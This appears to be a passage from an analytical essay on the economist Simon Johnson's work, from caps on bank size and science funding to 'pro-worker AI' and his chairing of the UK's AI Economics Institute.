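*13 Bankers* takes its title from the bank executives who met President Obama at the White House in March 2009. It proposes limiting each bank's assets to 4 percent of GDP, or 2 percent for investment banks. These limits were then about $570 billion and $285 billion, and only the six largest banks exceeded them. If four commercial banks and two investment banks were at their limits, their combined assets would equal 20 percent of GDP, not far above the 17 percent of the mid-1990s. Johnson repeated the 4 percent limit in Common Dreams' *Simon Johnson, Big Banks, and the Populist Moment* (2011).

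Johnson based the limit on GDP because a limit based on the size of the financial system would grow during a bubble. If every bank doubled in size, each would keep the same share of the system, but its failure would do about twice as much damage relative to the economy. A 1994 law had a similar weakness. It barred banks from acquiring more than 10 percent of the country's deposits through mergers, but the biggest banks grew mainly by borrowing in financial markets, and Johnson told the Senate that regulators had given three of them waivers.

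In 2010 Brown and Ted Kaufman, another Democratic senator, proposed an amendment to the financial reform bill that became the Dodd–Frank Act. According to Delaware Liberal (2010), it would have limited each bank to 10 percent of all deposits, and its other liabilities to 2 percent of GDP, or 3 percent for financial firms that were not banks. It would also have required equity, the owners' money, of at least 6 percent of assets. The Senate rejected it 61 to 33 on 6 May. Peak Newsroom (2010) reports that 27 Democrats voted against it and three Republicans for it, and that Christopher Dodd, who chaired the banking committee, said size alone was not a cause for concern. The Senate passed the main bill two weeks later.

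The Nation's *Financial Oligarchy Prevails As 27 Senate Dems Join GOP* treated the vote as proof of Johnson's thesis. The vote fits the thesis, but senators who simply agreed with Dodd would have voted the same way. In a letter with the finance professor Anat Admati and 11 others, Johnson (2012) backed a new version of the proposal with a 10 percent equity requirement. He later supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to cap each firm's total exposure at 3 percent of GDP. Neither became law. The Center for American Progress (2014) found that the biggest banks were by then 37 percent larger than before the crash.

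### Would smaller banks be safer?

The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked about a different cap, 4 percent of the banking industry's assets. Markus Brunnermeier of Princeton replied that the firms that caused the trouble in 2008, Lehman and Bear Stearns, were among the smaller ones. HuffPost (2010) also reported that Lehman would have met the Brown–Kaufman limits. That report seems wrong, because three percent of GDP was about $430 billion and Lehman owed more than $600 billion when it failed. Lehman was also more than twice the size of the limit *13 Bankers* proposed for investment banks. It is therefore a poor argument against Johnson's cap, although it does show that a firm much smaller than Citigroup can bring down others.

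Kenneth Judd of Stanford raised a harder objection for Johnson, that many banks taking the same risk are no safer than a few. Splitting a bank into ten does little good if all ten hold the same bad mortgages. Johnson answers such objections by saying that some banks will always fail and that small failures do less damage. He cites CIT Group, a lender with about $80 billion in assets, which the government was prepared to let fail in 2009, whereas it had treated Goldman Sachs, with over $1 trillion, as too big to fail. His argument holds when one bank fails because of its own mistakes, but not when all the banks fail together.

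The bank failures of 2023 gave each side some support. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets, less than 1 percent of GDP, while Johnson's cap would by then have been about $1 trillion. The government still guaranteed all its deposits, including those above the insurance limit, because it feared runs on similar banks. So even a bank far below the cap was not left to fail in the ordinary way. But when Credit Suisse got into trouble the same month, the Swiss authorities set aside their plan for winding it down and arranged for UBS to buy it, which made the country's largest bank larger. Johnson had predicted in 2010 that special procedures for closing giant international banks would not work well in practice. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase bought the failed First Republic Bank under an exception to the 10 percent deposit limit.

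Large banks may also be more efficient. *The Quiet Coup* conceded that breaking them up would have real efficiency costs, but a year later Johnson told the Senate that there was no evidence of economies of scale above $100 billion in assets. He cited research in which the gains disappeared below $10 billion. He also borrowed the economist Edward Kane's argument that if large banks do no better than medium-sized ones despite borrowing at subsidised rates, they must otherwise be less efficient. But much of the research Johnson cited dates from the 1990s and early 2000s, when there were few very large banks to study, so it is better evidence that mergers had disappointed than that a $2 trillion bank has no advantages.

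Many economists would rather make banks hold more capital. A bank with $100 of assets and $6 of equity becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 6 percent of their value. With $20 of equity, it could survive a loss three times as large. Darrell Duffie of Stanford and Eric Maskin of Harvard told the Kent Clark Center they preferred this approach. The Minneapolis Fed proposed requiring banks with over $250 billion in assets to hold capital equal to 23.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets.

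Johnson wants much more capital too, 20 to 25 percent in his 2010 testimony, but he thinks it would not be enough, because banks can game the calculations and regulators give way under political pressure. He noted that analysts expected the new rules to leave large banks with less capital than Lehman had reported just before it failed. But regulators can give way on size as well, as Johnson's own example of the waivers from the 1994 limit shows. High capital requirements look like the better tool for preventing failures, since they would also have helped at Silicon Valley Bank. The stronger reason for a size cap, and the one *The Quiet Coup* began with, is that a very large bank with plenty of capital still has a great deal of political power, which it can use to get the requirement lowered.

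### Public debt and later policy roles

Johnson and Kwak's next book, *White House Burning* (2012), is about the American national debt. The title refers to 1814, when British troops burned the White House during a war the government had struggled to pay for, partly because it was reluctant to raise taxes. The book argues that the country can afford its main social programmes if it collects more revenue. Johnson also joined the Systemic Risk Council, a private group that presses for stronger financial regulation, and an advisory committee on how to close large failing banks. He later joined the board of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that the government had rescued in 2008. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, he helped design a price cap on Russian oil, meant to reduce the Kremlin's income while keeping the oil on the market.

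## From science funding to artificial intelligence

Johnson wrote his next book after *White House Burning* with Jonathan Gruber, an MIT economist best known for his work on health insurance. *Jump-Starting America* (2019) proposed spending more public money on science. It argued that government-funded science had created whole industries after the Second World War, and that the United States had since let the funding decline.

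### Research money for more places

Federal spending on research and development peaked at nearly 2 percent of GDP in the mid-1960s and was about 0.7 percent when the book came out. Companies increased their spending over the same period, but they have little reason to pay for discoveries that their competitors can also use. Johnson and Gruber proposed an extra $100 billion of public money a year, about half a percent of GDP, which would have reversed well under half of the decline.

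Johnson and Jonathan Gruber wanted to spend much of the research money away from Boston, San Francisco and other established technology centres, where expensive housing keeps many workers out. They found 102 metropolitan areas with a large enough workforce, plenty of graduates and affordable homes, then ranked them on measures such as workers' skills, the strength of local research and the cost of living. Rochester, New York, came first. Cities would bid for the money, so the ranking was only a guide to likely candidates. It also doesn't show that funding would turn a promising city into a technology centre. Rochester already had many skilled engineers when Kodak, once its largest employer, declined.

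The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidising semiconductor factories, included part of the plan. It authorised $10 billion over five years for regional technology hubs, but Congress initially provided only $500 million. Johnson's biography at the Hamilton Project, a policy programme at the Brookings Institution, presents the act as a sign of bipartisan support for the book's proposal. Johnson himself told The Tech that the recommendation helped, but that Congress acted largely because COVID had reminded people that science matters.

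*Jump-Starting America* mostly assumes that more innovation will mean more good jobs, and discusses where those jobs should be. Johnson's next book questions that assumption.

### Why productivity may not raise wages

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson criticise what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that when technology makes workers more productive, their wages must rise too. They argue that an employer bids up wages only if hiring another worker has become more worthwhile, which average output per worker does not measure.

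In a hypothetical warehouse, ten people pack 1,000 parcels a day. The owner installs robots that pack the same number with two people watching. Output per worker rises from 100 parcels to 500, but an extra worker would add almost nothing. The warehouse would need ten people again only if it sold five times as much. If the owner had instead bought equipment that let the packers repair returned goods, the firm would have had a new reason to hire people and to pay more to those who were good at repairs.

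Economists use "the direction of technology" to mean the balance between automation, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, and the creation of new tasks that need human skill. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the technology itself does not determine this balance. People with the money and status to choose it tend to choose what suits them, much as rulers did in the research on institutions and as Johnson thought the largest banks had done with financial regulation.

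An employer can even profit from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose a worker produces $100 of goods a day and earns $60. The best job the worker could get elsewhere would produce and pay only $40. A machine can do the same work for $50 a day. The firm gains $10 by buying it and the worker loses $20, so together they are $10 worse off. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at jobs that pay more than workers could get elsewhere.

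### The weavers and the railways

The clearest case is British textiles. Acemoglu, Johnson and the MIT labour economist David Autor summarise the history in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026). Inventions such as the spinning jenny made yarn much cheaper, which at first increased the demand for weavers. Then weaving moved into factories too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century. The factories did not need their skill, and mostly hired children and unmarried women for low-paid, often dangerous work.

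Wages did eventually rise. The three economists attribute this chiefly to new tasks: technical jobs in new manufacturing industries, better-paid work on the railways, and clerical and accounting posts. They see the same process in the United States, where more than 60 percent of workers in 2018 had jobs in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Since about 1980, though, new work has appeared mainly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, many of which require a degree, while automation has removed factory and clerical jobs. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016.

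The weavers' experience shows that productivity and pay can move in opposite directions for decades. It is weaker evidence that society must steer technology to make pay rise with productivity again. Investors built the railways to make money, and no government chose them as a way to create skilled jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson also give trade unions and the widening of the vote much of the credit for helping workers claim a share of the gains. That seems right, but it is an argument about bargaining power and would hold whichever machines the investors had built.

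The book's proposals cover both bargaining power and technology. Acemoglu and Johnson would:

- subsidise technology that complements workers, and pay for more training;
- stop taxing labour more heavily than equipment and software;
- break up the largest technology companies and tax digital advertising;
- give people more control over their data;
- strengthen unions and other groups that can counter corporate power;
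- consider a wealth tax and improve the safety net, though without a universal basic income, which they regard as accepting that most people will have nothing useful to contribute.

In August 2026 The Economist attacked Acemoglu's work, including this book. In a passage quoted in the blog post *I can't help it, the road just rolls out behind me*, the magazine complained that the book "plays down a much more compelling claim", that technological progress has made the average person many times richer than before industrialisation. Ozturk replies in *The Economist versus Acemoglu* that technology can make a society richer without automatically sharing the gains. Both points are true. The important disagreement is over how long workers must wait for their share, since a weaver who was 30 in 1815 was unlikely to live to see the recovery.

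### What makes AI pro-worker

Johnson now co-directs MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work with Acemoglu and Autor. In a February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project, the three try to identify which uses of AI would help workers. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities". In MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained*, Johnson described the idea more simply as using AI in a way that increases the demand for human expertise.

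The definition is hard to meet because expertise is valuable only when it is both useful and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both prevent collisions, but American controllers earn about $145,000 a year and guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn the guard's job in a few days. The paper sorts technologies into five types, only one of which unambiguously meets the definition.

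| Type of technology | Example | Value of existing or new expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Little change | Ambiguous |
| Automation | Robot that installs cables | Falls | Falls | No |
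| Expertise-levelling | Oximeter that lets a technician measure blood oxygen | Rises for newcomers, may fall for others | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that need skilled installers | Rises | Rises | Yes |

The paper illustrates this with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The first guides an untrained person through every repair, so airlines no longer need to pay for a mechanic's training. The second helps qualified mechanics diagnose rare faults, but also lets beginners compete with them. The third teaches mechanics to service spacecraft, which hardly anyone does yet, so no one is worse off.

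Their real examples are harder to classify. Schneider Electric's assistant for engineers and electricians reportedly halves the time engineers spend on maintenance reports, which by itself saves labour. The authors expect it to raise demand for both occupations, but have no wage data. A Chinese delivery platform gave deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers a chatbot that makes phone calls for them, which closed the gap between their customer ratings and those of other couriers. The chatbot clearly helps those workers, but other couriers could already phone customers, so by the paper's own table it looks more like an expertise-levelling technology than a source of new tasks.

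Acemoglu and colleagues think the market produces too little pro-worker AI. Managers may favor automation to weaken unions or capture pay above the going rate, as in the $60 example. The leading AI companies already know how to sell automation software, and the field's goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines that exceed people at nearly everything. The economists concede they have only anecdotal evidence of how much AI investment goes into automation.

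They suggest nine policies:

1. Use public spending on health care and education to encourage AI that supports staff. Government insurance programmes pay for 43 percent of American health care, and public money covers 92 percent of school spending.
2. Hire more AI experts in government.
3. Direct research grants towards AI that works well with people.
4. Award some of the money through competitive prizes.
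5. Tax the hiring and training of workers no more heavily than investment in equipment and software.
6. Enforce competition law against the dominant AI firms.
7. Give workers a say in how employers use AI.
8. Protect workers and artists whose output companies use to train AI.
9. Relax licensing rules, so that nurses with good tools, for example, can do some of what doctors do now.

### Can governments tell the difference in advance?

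The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in the definition. If a tool expands many people's capabilities, their expertise becomes less scarce and may lose value. He points out that universal schooling did this to the few who could already read, and nobody calls it anti-worker. He also thinks that economists cannot reliably predict what a technology will do to jobs, and calls the nine policies a "laundry list" without a clear link to any market failure. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, takes up his criticism and adds that the effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no plan made in Washington could control.

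The schooling example exposes a weakness in the argument, since a policy that keeps expertise scarce can help experts at everyone else's expense. Johnson and his co-authors seem to recognise this when they recommend looser licensing, which would help newcomers compete with established professionals. That may well be good policy, but it promotes the same levelling of expertise that they decline to call pro-worker.

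They also supply some of the best evidence for the point about prediction. They compare Empowerment Companion, an assistant that coaches cleaners through their work, with Flex, the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that the intention differs. They admit they don't know whether employers will end up using Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex, and a government funding it could not know either.

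This is a serious problem for grants, prizes and procurement, where an official has to pick projects. It matters much less for the tax proposal. If the tax code favours software over workers, the government can remove the bias without predicting what any particular program will do. Competition policy doesn't depend on such predictions either. Gans is therefore too harsh when he says none of the policies has an obvious link to a bias in the market, though he is right about several.

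Critics on the left also want more detail. Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026) defends Acemoglu against the magazine but describes his proposals as "all too vague". Ozturk, another defender, reports that The Economist asked who the "we" that should steer AI is. He accepts that this is a fair question, since companies can capture governments and unions do not represent everyone, but he answers that executives and investors already steer it. That is a good reason to want public influence over AI, but an official could not use it to decide which tool to fund.

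Noah Smith, an economics blogger, sees a contradiction with another 2026 paper, by Acemoglu, Autor and two others, in which places with low birth rates had faster wage growth because firms there adopted labour-saving technology. He asks why people should fear automation now if it raised wages there. The framework Johnson shares with them can explain this finding, because it allows automation to raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. But the finding does make the warning less general, since automation is much less threatening when it fills a shortage of workers than when it creates a surplus.

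### The AI Economics Institute

Johnson's appointment as chair of the UK's AI Economics Institute on 8 June 2026 gave him a chance to get better evidence. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes it as a joint research body of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute collects and analyses data on how AI affects productivity, jobs and growth, and builds models of what might happen next. Government departments remain responsible for setting policy. A director and a chief economist run the institute's operations and analysis under Johnson.

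*AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), the UK government's prospectus for the Institute, includes the questions of how AI changes the split of income between workers and owners and "what are the conditions for pro-worker AI". Most existing studies estimate which tasks AI could do, whereas the Institute wants to know how firms actually use it. That would help with the problem Gans raises, because even if officials could not predict a tool's effects, they could find out sooner whether it was replacing people.

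Much of that information belongs to companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a joint statement promising to collaborate closely with the government, including by sharing insights about how people in Britain use AI. The government committed to setting up a working group with them by the end of June. The statement does not list any data they must hand over. The UK government's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders* names 33 other signatories to a separate agreement on workplace use, including Rolls-Royce, HSBC and Microsoft. It also announces a prize, led by Johnson, for organisations that use AI to create job opportunities or help workers adapt.

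The arrangement carries a risk that Johnson knows well from banking, where regulators relied on the industry's expertise and came to share its outlook. The Institute needs the goodwill of companies that would benefit from reassuring findings. It is also part of the government, which announced it at an AI Adoption Summit alongside a plan to make Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7. The Institute says it will publish "selected analysis", so an early test of its independence will be whether it publishes findings that embarrass its partners.

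### If AI can do the new tasks too

In *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China's 'over-automation' problem*, an interview published on 27 July, Johnson said it was too early to be sure, but the likely "default" was for AI to replace many people who do fairly routine work (Wong, 2026). He expected this to affect the middle of organisations, including compliance staff, people who process information and early-career white-collar workers. He said banks would still need people to look after wealthy clients, but AI could already handle much of the customer service and paperwork.

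This is consistent with his call for a different direction, since a default is what happens if nobody intervenes. But some of his earlier case for optimism rested on the limits of AI. *Power and Progress* argued that people rely on social and practical understanding that AI lacked. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore expected much of AI to be "so-so automation", which replaces workers while adding little to productivity. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than about 0.66 percent over ten years. Ozturk reports that Acemoglu has since acknowledged that he did not fully anticipate the rapid development of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, and that he may have underestimated AI's uses in science.

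The book's view of what AI can do is now out of date. Its economic prediction is still unresolved, because a capable system raises productivity only once firms reorganise around it. In June the Institute's prospectus described evidence of such gains as limited, whether in individual firms or whole economies. Employment totals alone cannot show whether workers are losing out. After ride-hailing apps arrived, the number of American taxi and ride-hailing drivers rose, but their average earnings fell from 67 percent of the national average in 2000 to 55 percent in 2018.

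The 2026 paper relies on a narrower limit, reliability. It argues that a tool must be nearly flawless to replace an expert, while one that assists an expert can make mistakes and still be useful, so AI will usually work better as a collaborator. But human experts make mistakes too, and an employer may accept a machine that makes slightly more of them at a tenth of the cost. The argument also weakens as AI improves.

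A bigger difficulty is that AI might learn new jobs as quickly as people can, in which case inventing them would not necessarily increase the demand for workers. The railways helped British workers because no machine could do the accounts or drive the trains. This possibility makes Johnson's warning about workers' bargaining power more urgent, but it also makes his preferred remedy less likely to work. He and his co-authors said in February that they believed AGI was distant, though they could not rule it out, and that it would be foolish to plan only for a future in which it arrives. It would be equally unwise to ignore that possibility. None of their nine policies would do much for people whose expertise was no longer in demand, whereas the wealth tax and stronger safety net proposed in *Power and Progress* might.
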